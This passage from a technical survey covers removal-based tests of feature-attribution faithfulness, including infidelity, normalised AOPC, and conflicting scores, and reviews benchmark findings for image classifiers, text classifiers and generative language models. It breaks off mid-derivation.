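$$\sum_{i \in S} r_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\setminus S}).$$

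This condition is the same as completeness when *n* is the total number of inputs, and only leave-one-out scores satisfy it when *n* is 1. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they study, including integrated gradients and one form of LRP, can satisfy it for all *n* only if the model behaves linearly. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows that two redundant inputs, like "great" and "superb" in the earlier film review, would each need a score of 0, but the two scores would also need to add up to 1.

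Since exact agreement is impossible in general, Ancona and colleagues measure correlation. For each *n*, they remove one hundred random sets of *n* inputs and correlate the sets' summed relevance scores with the resulting drops in the output. They vary *n* from one to about 80% of the inputs and average the correlations over about a thousand examples per dataset.

In a deletion test on a handwritten zero, Ancona and colleagues noticed that the output fell faster at first with leave-one-out scores, but after about 20 pixels it had fallen further with integrated gradients. The correlations between scores and output changes followed the same pattern. Leave-one-out scores best matched the effect of small removals and got steadily worse as more pixels were removed together. Ancona and colleagues therefore recommend integrated gradients and similar methods for measuring the joint effect of many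 inputs. They conclude that the two methods serve different goals, not that one is better.

### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replace the correlation with a squared error and allow any kind of change to the input. If *I* is the amount subtracted from the input, drawn at random from a distribution that the tester chooses, then

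$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\Big(\sum_i I_i r_i - \big[f(x) - f(x - I)\big]\Big)^2\right].$$

Lower is better. If each word is simply present (1) or absent (0), the sum is the total relevance of the removed words.

Unlike the correlation, infidelity depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose the tester removes either "good" or "not" from the invented review, with equal probability. The output actually falls by 0.1 without "good" and by 0.4 without "not".

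| Score for "good" | Score for "not" | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.085 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.090 |

The explanation in the second row has the right order and proportions, but its scores are twice as large as they should be. Its infidelity is almost as bad as that of the explanation with the words in the wrong order. Infidelity is therefore a poor choice for evaluating methods whose scores are meant only as a ranking. Yeh and colleagues also advise against comparing raw gradients with scores that include the input's value, because the two have different units.

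The tester's choice of the distribution of input changes largely determines which explanation method can score best. Yeh and colleagues prove that as the change to a single input shrinks, the best possible explanation approaches the gradient. If the test instead sets one input at a time to zero, the best explanation multiplied by the input is the leave-one-out score. If it removes whole sets of inputs with certain probabilities, that product is the Shapley value. Yeh and colleagues present these results as a way to unify and design explanation methods.

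### Order, size and sign

| Score | What it takes from the explanation | Changes to the relevance scores that leave it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, sufficiency (one length) | Which inputs are selected | Any that keep the same inputs selected |
| AOPC, deletion, insertion | The order | Any that keep the order |
| Decision flip | The order up to the flip | Any that keep this part of the order |
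| Sensitivity-*n* correlation | Relative sizes and signs | Multiplying all by a positive number, or adding a constant to all |
| Infidelity | Exact sizes and signs | In general, none |

When an erasure score uses only the order of the inputs, the sign of an input's attribution affects the score only through the input's rank, so a paper should state whether it ranked inputs by raw attributions or by their absolute values.

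The sign of an input's effect can also depend on which output is measured. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, describe inputs that raise the logit of a class but raise the logits of other classes more, which lowers the probability of the first class. An explanation of the logit can therefore look wrong in a test that measures probabilities.

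### Normalised AOPC

Researchers often use these scores to compare models, for instance to show that a new training method makes a model easier to explain. Edin and colleagues argue that comparing AOPC across models is unreliable because the best and worst AOPC that any ranking can reach differ from model to model. They found eleven studies that make such comparisons, including one by Hase and colleagues on training with incomplete texts.

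They demonstrate this with four small functions of four on-off inputs. All four output 1 when every input is on.

| Function | Lowest reachable AOPC | Highest reachable AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2*x*₁ + 0.3*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃ + 0.4*x*₄ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1*x*₂ + 0.7*x*₃ + 0.2*x*₄ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 if *x*₁ or *x*₂, plus 0.3 if *x*₃ or *x*₄ | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 if *x*₁ and *x*₂, plus 0.3 if *x*₃ and *x*₄ | 0.65 | 0.925 |

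The weights are the correct explanation for both weighted sums, but they score 0.75 on the first and 0.90 on the second, only because the second function concentrates its weight on one input. The other two functions are a more extreme case, since the worst possible ranking for the "and" function scores 0.65, higher than the 0.60 for the best possible ranking of the "or" function.

The remedy is to rescale each score by the limits for that model and input:

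$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

The formula in the paper subtracts the highest value in the numerator, but the paper's algorithm subtracts the lowest, which gives the intended range of 0 to 1.

#### Finding the limits

The exact method tries every order of removal. Twelve words can be removed in 479 million orders, but these pass through only 4,096 different sets of words, so a program that stores the outputs needs at most 4,096 runs of the model. Longer texts have too many sets even for this, so Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds orders one word at a time and keeps only the *B* best unfinished ones at each step. They run it once for the highest value and once for the lowest.

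A beam width of 5 was enough for most of their datasets, but news articles needed 1,000. They suggest doubling the width until the limits stop changing. With a width of 5, a text of 100 tokens took about a minute on one A100 graphics processor, and a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. If a method's normalised score is above 1, the search has missed a better order and the beam is too narrow.

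#### What changes after normalisation

Edin and colleagues tested twelve language models and eight explanation methods on five datasets. On short Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first model but far below it for the second.

Normalisation often changed the order of the models. On the news articles, the rank correlation between the models' order before and after normalisation was only 0.25 (1 means no change) for the most-relevant-first test. The order of explanation methods within a model was much more stable, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.99. For a single text, the order of methods cannot change, because every method's score is rescaled in the same way. The order based on average scores can change slightly because texts with a narrow range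 now count for more.

A tester therefore needs the extra computation to compare models, but can usually skip it when comparing methods on one model. The correction adjusts only for the range of scores. The search for the highest value picks the order that lowers the output most, even if the drop comes from the model's reaction to strange inputs. Interactions between features also remain a problem. Shapley values for the "and" function put *x*₁ and *x*₂ first, which gives an AOPC of 0.85 and a normalised score of 0.73. The best order removes *x*₁ and then *x*₃, because removing *x*₂ has no further effect once *x*₁ is gone.

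### Three scores with three different winners

Two scores conflict on the "good, not bad" review. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can all conflict with one another on a single prediction. Their model has four on-off inputs and outputs 20 when all are on. Switching an input on never lowers the output, so the conflict does not depend on evidence against the class. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations and use the top two inputs of each as its rationale.

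| Relevance scores | Top two inputs | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does better in one comparison. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any one input, but its top two inputs are the worst pair both to keep and to remove. Dividing all the numbers by 20 turns the outputs into probabilities without changing any ranking.

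### Is faithfulness incompletely specified?

Shanklin and colleagues explain such conflicts by arguing that faithfulness is only partly defined. Everyone in this debate agrees that a faithful explanation is accurate about the model, but only a definite claim can be accurate, and a list of highlighted words isn't one. The list could mean that the prediction depends on these words or that these words are enough for it. Relevance scores could be a ranking or forecasts of how much the output will fall. Each evaluation score tests one of these readings.

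Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, had already called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". They propose to complete it by requiring the model's actual chain of decisions to match what people take the explanation to mean. Shanklin and colleagues let the requirement depend more on the setting, including any rules about what the explanation has to disclose.

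Their main case is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the reasons named. If the credit-use figure was an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

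Ranking reasons by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this notice, but if either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, this rule would give both a score of zero. The purpose of the notice might settle which rule the lender should use, but the word "faithful" does not. Similarly, when two explanation methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which one is correct, because the answer depends on which mathematical properties one wants.

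### Or is the measurement faulty?

Others treat disagreement as a sign that the tests are flawed. Shanklin and colleagues cite a study concluding that some of the scores "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". On this view, researchers should find the source of the error and remove it.

Cai and colleagues attribute much of the poor performance of established methods on ROAR to removing pixels in order of signed score, which leaves pixels with strongly negative scores in the image. Such pixels often show features that several classes share, and a retrained network can learn the class from them. Ranking pixels by the absolute value of their scores improved the results, as it had for Hooker and colleagues.

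So some contradictions do come from faulty procedures. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked pixels and retrain on those, which improves the measurement but also changes what is being measured. They say ROAR tests whether an explanation finds *all* the inputs relevant to the task, while their version tests whether it finds inputs that influenced the model's decisions.

In the four-input proof and in "good, not bad", the scores conflict even though every output is exact, so measurement error cannot explain the conflict. The proof shows that such reversals are possible, but not how often they happen on real networks. A tester can partly separate the two causes by keeping the claim fixed and changing only the procedure, for example by drawing more random sets. If the results converge, the earlier disagreement was measurement error.

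The replacement value is harder to classify, and Shanklin and colleagues accept that it could be part of either the heatmap's claim or the measurement. Black is part of the claim if the heatmap is meant to explain why the output differs from the output for a black image. If the heatmap is meant to show what the network would do without a region, black only approximates the region's absence, and a poor approximation can make the measurement wrong.

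## What removal tests have found about image classifiers

Samek and colleagues compared three kinds of explanation on one convolutional architecture, and LRP ranked first. Later studies have tested many more methods, using images and networks very different from those of 2015. The rankings in these studies depend so much on the network and the images that a method's success in one published test is weak evidence that it will do well elsewhere.

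### Which methods beat a random ranking

In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) tested 17 explanation methods on eight image collections. They used a small convolutional network for two sets of 28 by 28 greyscale images, ResNet20 for three sets of 32 by 32 colour images, and ResNet18 for three sets of photographs, including ImageNet. They took 256 correctly classified images from each collection. They replaced pixels with the average value of the training data and stopped the deletion tests at 15% of the pixels. They also measured insertion, Sensitivity-*n* and the effect of removing whole segments. For each measure, a method passed if it beat a map of random numbers by a statistically significant margin.

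Most methods passed by nearly every score when tested on handwritten digits. Several did clearly worse than the rest on Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing in the same format, even though the network had the same design. These were Grad-CAM and its variants, deconvolution, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and VarGrad.

On five of the six colour image datasets, the results depended on how coarse the maps were. Methods that score whole patches, such as Grad-CAM and LIME, did best on some measures, while methods that score single pixels did best on others. The single-pixel methods included DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference input. Gevaert and colleagues suspect that coarse and fine maps need different tests.

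Kakati and Puhan's test of MambaLIFT, their extension of DeepLIFT, shows how much the scores of different methods can differ. The test uses VMamba, an image network that processes the patches as four sequences and carries a running state along each. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs not used for development, replaced 10% of the pixels at a time with the mean colour, and measured the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves. They tracked the logit, so the areas can exceed 1.

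| Ranking | Smaller network (VMamba-T) | Larger network (VMamba-B) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Integrated gradients, mean-colour baseline | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| LRP with a special rule for normalisation layers | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.36 | 1.07 |
| Integrated gradients, noise baselines | 2.54 | 2.68 |
| MambaLRP (LRP adapted to this type of network) | 3.88 | 3.72 |
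| MambaLIFT | 4.16 | 3.81 |

Gradient times input did about as well as chance in this test. Its area was positive for 51% of the images on the smaller network and 46% on the larger one, compared with about 50% for a random ranking.

The choice of baseline made a large difference to integrated gradients. Pham and colleagues had found that explanations did better when they used the same replacement as the test, but here the mean-colour baseline, which matched the test, did far worse than noise. The noise version averages four explanations, but that is probably not the main reason it did better, because a single blurred baseline scored 2.11 on the development images and the mean colour only 0.32. A paper that reports a result for "integrated gradients" without naming the baseline therefore omits a choice that can change the score several times over.

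### Changing the images or the network

Gevaert and colleagues compared DeepLIFT more closely with DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with an approximation of Shapley values and takes much more computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better on 60% to 80% of the images by most scores. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, and on handwritten digits DeepLIFT did better on most images by almost every score. The study used a different network for each dataset, so the reversal may be due to the network as much as to the images.

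*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) compares 13 explanation methods across eight networks, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each network. Two of the networks are ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a plain vision transformer in which every image patch can draw on every other patch. The other six are newer designs that restrict attention to local windows, shrink the grid of patches between stages, mix in convolutions, or use a linear form of attention that needs less computation. The networks range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so the benchmark cannot separate the effects of design and size.

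One of its removal scores, the faithfulness estimate, hides 448 features at a time and measures how well the relevance scores match the changes in output. The paper does not state what value replaces the hidden features. A higher score is better, and a negative score means that features with high relevance tended to matter less.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | PVT-v2 | MaxViT-S | EfficientViT-B1 |
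|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.138 | −0.050 | **0.228** | **0.307** | 0.114 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.107 | −0.034 | −0.269 | −0.328 | 0.132 |
| Grad-CAM | **0.229** | 0.013 | −0.005 | −0.093 | 0.149 |
| RISE | 0.170 | **0.089** | −0.009 | 0.065 | **0.243** |
| LIME | 0.015 | −0.051 | −0.255 | −0.162 | 0.097 |

Grad-CAM ranked first on ResNet-50 but on none of the seven transformers. Sensitivity analysis, which ranked last among the real explanations in Samek and colleagues' test, ranked first on four of the transformers, and RISE ranked first on the other three. For the eleven methods that ran on all eight networks, the rank correlation between their order on ResNet-50 and their order on another network ranges from 0.58 for EfficientViT-B1 to −0.31 for MobileViT, a hybrid of convolutions and attention.

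Some of this variation may be due to chance. Across the eight networks, the differences between methods just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of scores (*p* = 0.055). Nishankar and colleagues think eight networks were too few to settle the matter. They measured how well rankings carry over using a localisation test, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object, and found an average rank correlation of 0.35.

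*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, September 2026) extends LRP to the newer transformers and compares the extended method with 14 others on ten networks. It also ranks the methods by localisation. HiLRP had the highest average localisation score across the transformers, but as the handwritten "3" showed, a method that marks the object does not necessarily mark what the network used.

### A removal score that was almost always zero

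Both papers report a second removal score, faithfulness correlation, which works much like Sensitivity-*n*. The August benchmark used only 20 random sets of 224 features for each image. The average scores ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, with no sign that any method did better than the others (*p* = 0.57). *HiLRP* gives exactly the same range and has the same first author, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

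The scores may be this close to zero because the test hid so little of each image. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so each random set covers less than half a percent of it. Hiding so few scattered pixels hardly changes the output, which leaves little change for the relevance scores to predict. *HiLRP* instead attributes the result to the robustness of modern transformers, whose output barely changes when a region is hidden. That seems less likely, because the scores for ResNet-50 were just as close to zero, and Jain and colleagues had found that black squares quickly change that network's predictions.

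If two lists of 20 numbers are unrelated, their correlation still varies around zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√19, or 0.23. The median standard deviation of the scores across images was 0.234, so on a single image, the scores also varied almost exactly as much as they would if relevance and output were unrelated.

The number of images is also in some doubt. The August benchmark reports 1,000, but *HiLRP*, which repeats most of its localisation figures to the last digit, reports 100 for the full comparison. By chance alone, an average over 1,000 images would have a standard deviation of only 0.007, which makes an average of 0.085 very unlikely. With 100 images, the standard deviation would be 0.023, which fits the reported range much better.

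Hiding larger areas separates the methods on transformers. *HiLRP* compares each explanation with Shapley values for segments of the image, estimated from 64 random orderings of the segments on each of 50 images. This comparison is a kind of removal test, because the estimates come from images with segments missing. On Swin-T, a transformer with windowed attention, the rank correlation was 0.53 for HiLRP, 0.52 for Grad-CAM and 0.19 for integrated gradients. On EfficientViT-B2, it was 0.42 for HiLRP, 0.24 for sensitivity analysis and 0.08 for Grad-CAM. The margin of error is about 0.06, so HiLRP's lead over Grad-CAM is clear only on EfficientViT-B2.

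### New methods tested by their inventors

Two of the 2026 studies each introduced an explanation method and ranked it first in removal tests. Two papers are too few to estimate how often this happens, and a new method may be better. But inventors also choose the competing methods, the settings and the replacement value, and they have little reason to publish a test that their method lost. Gevaert and colleagues and Nishankar and colleagues, who had no method of their own to promote, found no overall winner in their benchmarks.

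In *What Helps—and What Hurts*, Su and Luo (2026) present BiCAM, which combines attention weights with gradients in the later layers of a vision transformer and, unlike Grad-CAM, keeps negative scores. They tested it on ViT-B/16 using photographs that contained two classes of object, taken from VOC and COCO, which are collections of everyday scenes. They set each image's 196 patches to zero one by one and measured the areas under the LeRF and MoRF curves. They compared BiCAM with attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers; a version of LRP for transformers; and AGCAM, which also combines attention with gradients. They did not include a random ranking or state how many images they used.

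| Method | ImageNet, LeRF (higher is better) | ImageNet, MoRF (lower is better) | ImageNet, difference | VOC, difference | COCO, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.474 | 0.205 | 0.269 | 0.148 | 0.181 |
| LRP for transformers | 0.514 | 0.174 | 0.340 | 0.403 | 0.398 |
| AGCAM | 0.530 | **0.161** | 0.369 | 0.427 | 0.414 |
| BiCAM | **0.548** | 0.165 | **0.382** | **0.463** | **0.441** |

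On ImageNet, AGCAM ranks first if only the MoRF curve is used. BiCAM's overall lead there comes from the LeRF curve, probably because BiCAM keeps negative scores. A method that discards them cannot distinguish a patch that counts against the class from one that doesn't matter. BiCAM can rank the opposing patches last, and removing those first should keep the output high.

Su and Luo do not seem to have tuned BiCAM to win this test. On VOC, using all the layers raised the difference from 0.463 to 0.475, and smoothing the attention weights more heavily raised it to 0.490. They rejected both settings because the maps located objects less well. Their choice makes the win more credible, and is also a clear case of better localisation coming with a worse removal score.

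Kakati and Puhan tuned their settings with a removal test on a separate set of development images. MambaLIFT and MambaLRP each have a constant, γ, that gives some contributions extra weight in the convolutional layers. On the development images, raising γ from 0 to 0.25 increased MambaLRP's score from 1.89 to 3.85, and raising it from 0 to 0.15 increased MambaLIFT's from 2.79 to 4.10. Both gains were several times larger than the final gap between the methods. MambaLIFT's lead also depended on its noise references. With mean-colour references and γ at 0.25, it scored 3.82, slightly less than MambaLRP.

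All of this tuning used the mean colour as the replacement. When Kakati and Puhan repeated the final test with blurred pixels, MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP nearly disappeared:

| Network | Lead with mean colour | 95% interval | 95% interval with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba-T | 0.28 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| VMamba-B | 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.16 | −0.03 to 0.09 |

Before the test, the researchers decided to treat differences below 0.10 as unimportant. By that standard, the two methods were equivalent on the larger network, and MambaLIFT was at least no worse on the smaller one. MambaLIFT's lead over integrated gradients with noise baselines was much larger and remained in the blur test, at roughly one logit or more on both networks. The researchers report the blur test only for these three methods, so it is unknown whether the rest of the ranking would have held.

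Gevaert and colleagues also tried several replacements for the removed pixels and concluded that they give largely redundant information. On ImageNet, deletion scores using the mean value had a correlation of 0.87 with those using blur and 0.85 with those using noise. These correlations compare different images under the same explanation method, so they show only that an image with a high score under one replacement usually has a high score under another. Two explanation methods could still swap ranks, as Blücher and colleagues saw when they changed the set-up.

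With the mean colour, MambaLIFT's score is 7% better than MambaLRP's on the smaller network and 3% better on the larger one. On the smaller network, MambaLIFT takes between 3.2 and 8.7 seconds per image, depending on whether the four references run together or in turn, while MambaLRP takes 0.06 seconds. Part of the time difference arises because MambaLIFT's code uses higher numerical precision, but MambaLRP looks like the better choice for most uses.

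## What removal tests have found about text classifiers and language models

The ranking of explanation methods for image classifiers depends on the network and the images. Studies of text classifiers found the same kind of dependence, and two of them reached opposite results on the same set of film reviews.

### Deletion scores and human guesses

Dong Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, checked whether the explanations that do best in a deletion test are also the most informative to people about the classifier. The two tasks were to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and positive film reviews from negative ones. For each task, Nguyen trained a logistic regression, which adds up one weight per word, and a small neural network. In the deletion test, Nguyen removed words in order of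 importance until the predicted label changed. The table gives the average share of the text deleted by then, so lower is better.

| Ranking | Newsgroups, logistic regression | Newsgroups, neural network | Films, logistic regression | Films, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 86.2% | 88.8% | 65.9% | 68.4% |
| LIME, 500 samples | 43.9% | 53.3% | 17.5% | 19.7% |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 19.0% | 25.9% | 4.7% | 6.6% |
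| Leave-one-out | 16.0% | 26.6% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| Gradient | – | 22.3% | – | 6.4% |

The correct ranking of words is known for the logistic regression because its weights give each word's contribution directly, and leave-one-out recovers that ranking. LIME came close to the ranking with 5,000 samples but not with 500, so a poor result for LIME may only mean that the tester used too few samples.

Changing the predicted label of a film review took far fewer deletions than changing that of a newsgroup post. Nguyen suggests that a few words such as "terrific" determine the sentiment of a review, while the evidence for a topic is spread over many words. The result for a single text also depended heavily on the classifier's initial confidence. For the neural network on film reviews, the rank correlation between this confidence and the share of words deleted was between 0.81 and 0.93 for the real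 explanations.

In the second part of the study, crowdworkers saw a text with its 10 or 20 highest-ranked words highlighted and guessed the neural network's output, whether or not that output was correct. On film reviews, they guessed right 52% of the time with random highlights, 80% with LIME at 500 samples, and 85% to 87% with the three better explanations. People can often guess the output just by reading the review, so reviews that the network misclassified are a better test of the explanations. For positive reviews misclassified as negative, crowdworkers guessed right 36% of the time with ten random highlights and 78% with ten leave-one-out highlights.

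Deletion scores and human guesses agree on which methods are clearly bad, but much less on individual texts. On film reviews, the correlation between a text's AOPC and the share of workers who guessed correctly ranged from 0.15 to 0.37, depending on the predicted class and whether the prediction was right. On newsgroup posts, it ranged from −0.16 to 0.34. Nguyen calls these correlations moderate, but they seem weaker than that.

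An explanation can score well on a deletion test and still leave people wrong about the classifier, as happened with one email from the atheism group. The network confidently classified it as Christian because of words such as "thank", "question" and "seminary", and deleting a few of them changed the label. The workers saw the same words highlighted but guessed "atheism", because most of them mean nothing in particular to a reader who hasn't seen the training data. The explanation deserved its good score, and the workers' mistake shows only that a correct list of words may not be enough to understand a classifier.

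### Erasing attention weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used erasure to test attention. Jain and Wallace had asked whether attention weights match the importance of the input words. But in many networks, an encoder mixes information from other words into each word's vector before it reaches the attention layer. Serrano and Smith therefore tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance.

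They trained networks to sort questions by topic and to predict the ratings in film, business and product reviews. To erase a set *S* of vectors, they set its attention weights to zero and scaled up the others so that the total stayed at one:

$$\alpha'_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{1 - \sum_{j \in S}\alpha_j} \quad \text{for } i \notin S$$

They then reran only the final part of the network. Without the rescaling, the weighted average would shrink towards zero in a way that never happened in training.

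Erasing the vector with the highest weight nearly always had a larger effect than erasing a random one, and most exceptions were near ties. But even when its weight was 0.4 higher than the random vector's, the difference in effect was often close to zero. In most documents, erasing the highest-weighted vector did not change the decision. The evidence may be redundant, since several sentences in a question about sport can each be enough to identify the topic.

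Next, they erased vectors one at a time until the decision changed. They ordered the erasures by attention weight, at random, by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight, or by the gradient times the weight. Ordering by attention often took fewer erasures than the random order but clearly more than ordering by gradient. For each of the 16 networks with an encoder, the documents on which the gradient needed fewer erasures than attention outnumbered those on which it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1.

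How soon the decision changed depended heavily on the encoder. With a recurrent encoder, which can spread information across the whole text, the decision often stayed the same until most of the vectors were gone. It changed sooner with a convolutional encoder, which mixes only neighbouring words, and much sooner with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. Attention weights therefore seem most useful as an explanation when each vector still represents one word.

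The gradient rankings had an advantage in this test, because the gradient with respect to an attention weight estimates the effect of changing that weight. Their lead is therefore weak evidence that gradients are more faithful in general. Serrano and Smith's results still count against the attention ranking, because finding a smaller set of weights that changes the decision, by any method, shows that the ranking does not put such a set first.

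De Cao and colleagues' counting task gives a reason to doubt that an explanation has to identify the smallest such set. Wiegreffe and Pinter had made a similar point about definitions in their reply to Jain and Wallace. Two years later, the survey *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) still described the use of attention for interpretation as an open discussion.

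### Three architectures and three tasks

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared explanation methods on BERT, a convolutional network and an LSTM. The tasks were to judge how two sentences relate and to classify the sentiment of film reviews and tweets. They masked the top-ranked 10% of tokens, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and measured how well each network still classified the texts. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, averaged over several trained copies of each network. Lower is better, and each cell lists BERT, the convolutional network and the LSTM in that order.

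| Ranking | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (one value per task) | 56 | 49 | 56 |
| Gradient, vector length | 38 / 34 / 38 | 49 / 49 / 36 | 39 / 36 / 37 |
| Gradient times input, vector length | 37 / 32 / 38 | 50 / 49 / 36 | 37 / 36 / 37 |
| Gradient times input, average | 57 / 47 / 50 | 64 / 62 / 44 | 56 / 64 / 49 |
| Leave-one-out | 55 / 54 / 55 | 69 / 60 / 45 | 52 / 61 / 49 |
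| Shapley values, sampled | 56 / 52 / 51 | 66 / 60 / 44 | 53 / 65 / 54 |
| LIME | 48 / 56 / 52 | 59 / 59 / 44 | 42 / 66 / 55 |

Gradient methods did best in all nine combinations, but only when the scores for the entries of a word's vector were combined in a suitable way. Gradient times input was among the best methods when Atanasova and colleagues took the length of the score vector and among the worst when they averaged its entries. The more likely explanation is that positive and negative entries cancel out. Atanasova and colleagues think averaging smooths out the differences between words, but for the plain gradient it gave almost the same result as taking the length. Adding up the entries, a common choice that Arras and colleagues used to obtain their LRP scores, ranks words exactly as averaging does.

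The film reviews come from the same collection that Nguyen used, but the results are very different. On BERT and the convolutional network, leave-one-out, which was among Nguyen's best methods, did worse than a random ranking, and the best gradient methods only matched the random ranking.

The length of the reviews, which average 835 tokens, may be part of the reason. The first masking step removes more than 80 tokens, while Nguyen's neural network usually changed its label after losing about 6% of the words. Deleting a single word from such a long text may also barely affect BERT, which would make leave-one-out scores mostly noise. But noisy scores should perform about as well as random ones, not worse, so something else must also differ.

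The LSTM's explanations scored best on film reviews, with areas as low as 36, but it was also by far the worst classifier of these reviews, so its curves started lower and enclosed less area. Atanasova and colleagues conclude that most methods are more faithful on the convolutional network and suggest that this is because of its simple design. Their comparison has the same weakness as comparing AOPC across models, which Edin and colleagues criticised.

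Gradient rankings did well in all three studies, although the tasks and removal procedures differed. LIME's results depended much more on the setting. It came close to the known answer for Nguyen's logistic regression. On tweets, it clearly beat the random ranking with BERT but did worse than random with the convolutional network.

### When the model writes text

A classifier has a fixed list of classes, so a tester can choose one and follow its score. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, adds one token to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of these steps:

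$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Serrano and Smith warned that counting removals until the output changes does not work well for language models, because almost any alteration might change the next token. If the tester removes a word from the prompt and the model writes a new response, one different token near the start changes the context for every later token. The two responses may then differ at every position even if they give the same answer.

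The usual alternative is to keep the original response and measure how probable it is after the altered prompt:

$$\Delta(S) = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x_{\setminus S})$$

A test can compare the probabilities of the same response tokens before and after deleting part of the prompt, but this can understate the prompt's influence. Suppose a response mentions a name twice. After the tester deletes the name from the prompt, the first mention becomes improbable, but the second may stay probable because the model can copy it from the first.

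Giang Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that relevance scores for a language model have no fixed meaning until the tester specifies a "contract" of five things: the score to explain, what stays fixed, the target output, the process that generates it, and which inputs may receive relevance.

The last choice matters because the tokens a model has already written become inputs when it predicts the next token. A model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive relevance, "Le chien est" gets much of the relevance for "noir", since those words make an adjective likely. If only the prompt can receive relevance, most of it goes to "black". Both results are correct, but for different questions. Someone who wants to know why a summary contains an invented fact could look at a map that includes the earlier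 output tokens and wrongly conclude that the source document played no part. Giang Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy.

Giang Nguyen applied integrated gradients to the answers that the language model OLMoE gave to 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the relevance and the question 25%. Most of the rest went to the chat's formatting tokens. Allowing only the prompt to receive relevance also changed how the prompt tokens ranked by relevance, with a rank correlation of 0.63 between the rankings with and without this restriction.

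Changing the score from the logit to the probability or its logarithm also reordered the prompt tokens, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.62. Part of this effect is specific to integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path on which the probability changes. Leave-one-out scores would rank the tokens the same way for the probability and its logarithm, because the two always rise together.

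Giang Nguyen concludes that removal tests should alter only the inputs that may receive relevance, keep everything else fixed, and measure the same score that the explanation was meant to explain. In such a test on up to 12 token positions, integrated gradients beat random orders for 91% of the generated tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion. Beating random orders is a weak requirement, but the result is still useful because the relevance scores had failed the completeness check, which requires them to add up to the change in output. The size of this gap was only weakly related to the results of the removal tests (correlations of −0.26 and −0.22). A tester who rejected the explanations for failing completeness would have discarded informative rankings.

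### Replacing a prompt token with every alternative

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, keep the response fixed and remove one prompt token by averaging over everything that could stand in its place. If *x_{i→v}* is the prompt with token *v* at position *i*, the score is

$$r_i = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{\sum_v P(v \mid x_{\setminus i})\,P(y \mid x_{i \to v})}$$

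Kim and colleagues had used the same kind of average for classifiers and took the substitutes from BERT. Here the language model under test supplies them. It normally predicts a token only from the text before it, so Shilpika and colleagues use Bayes' rule to include the text after it:

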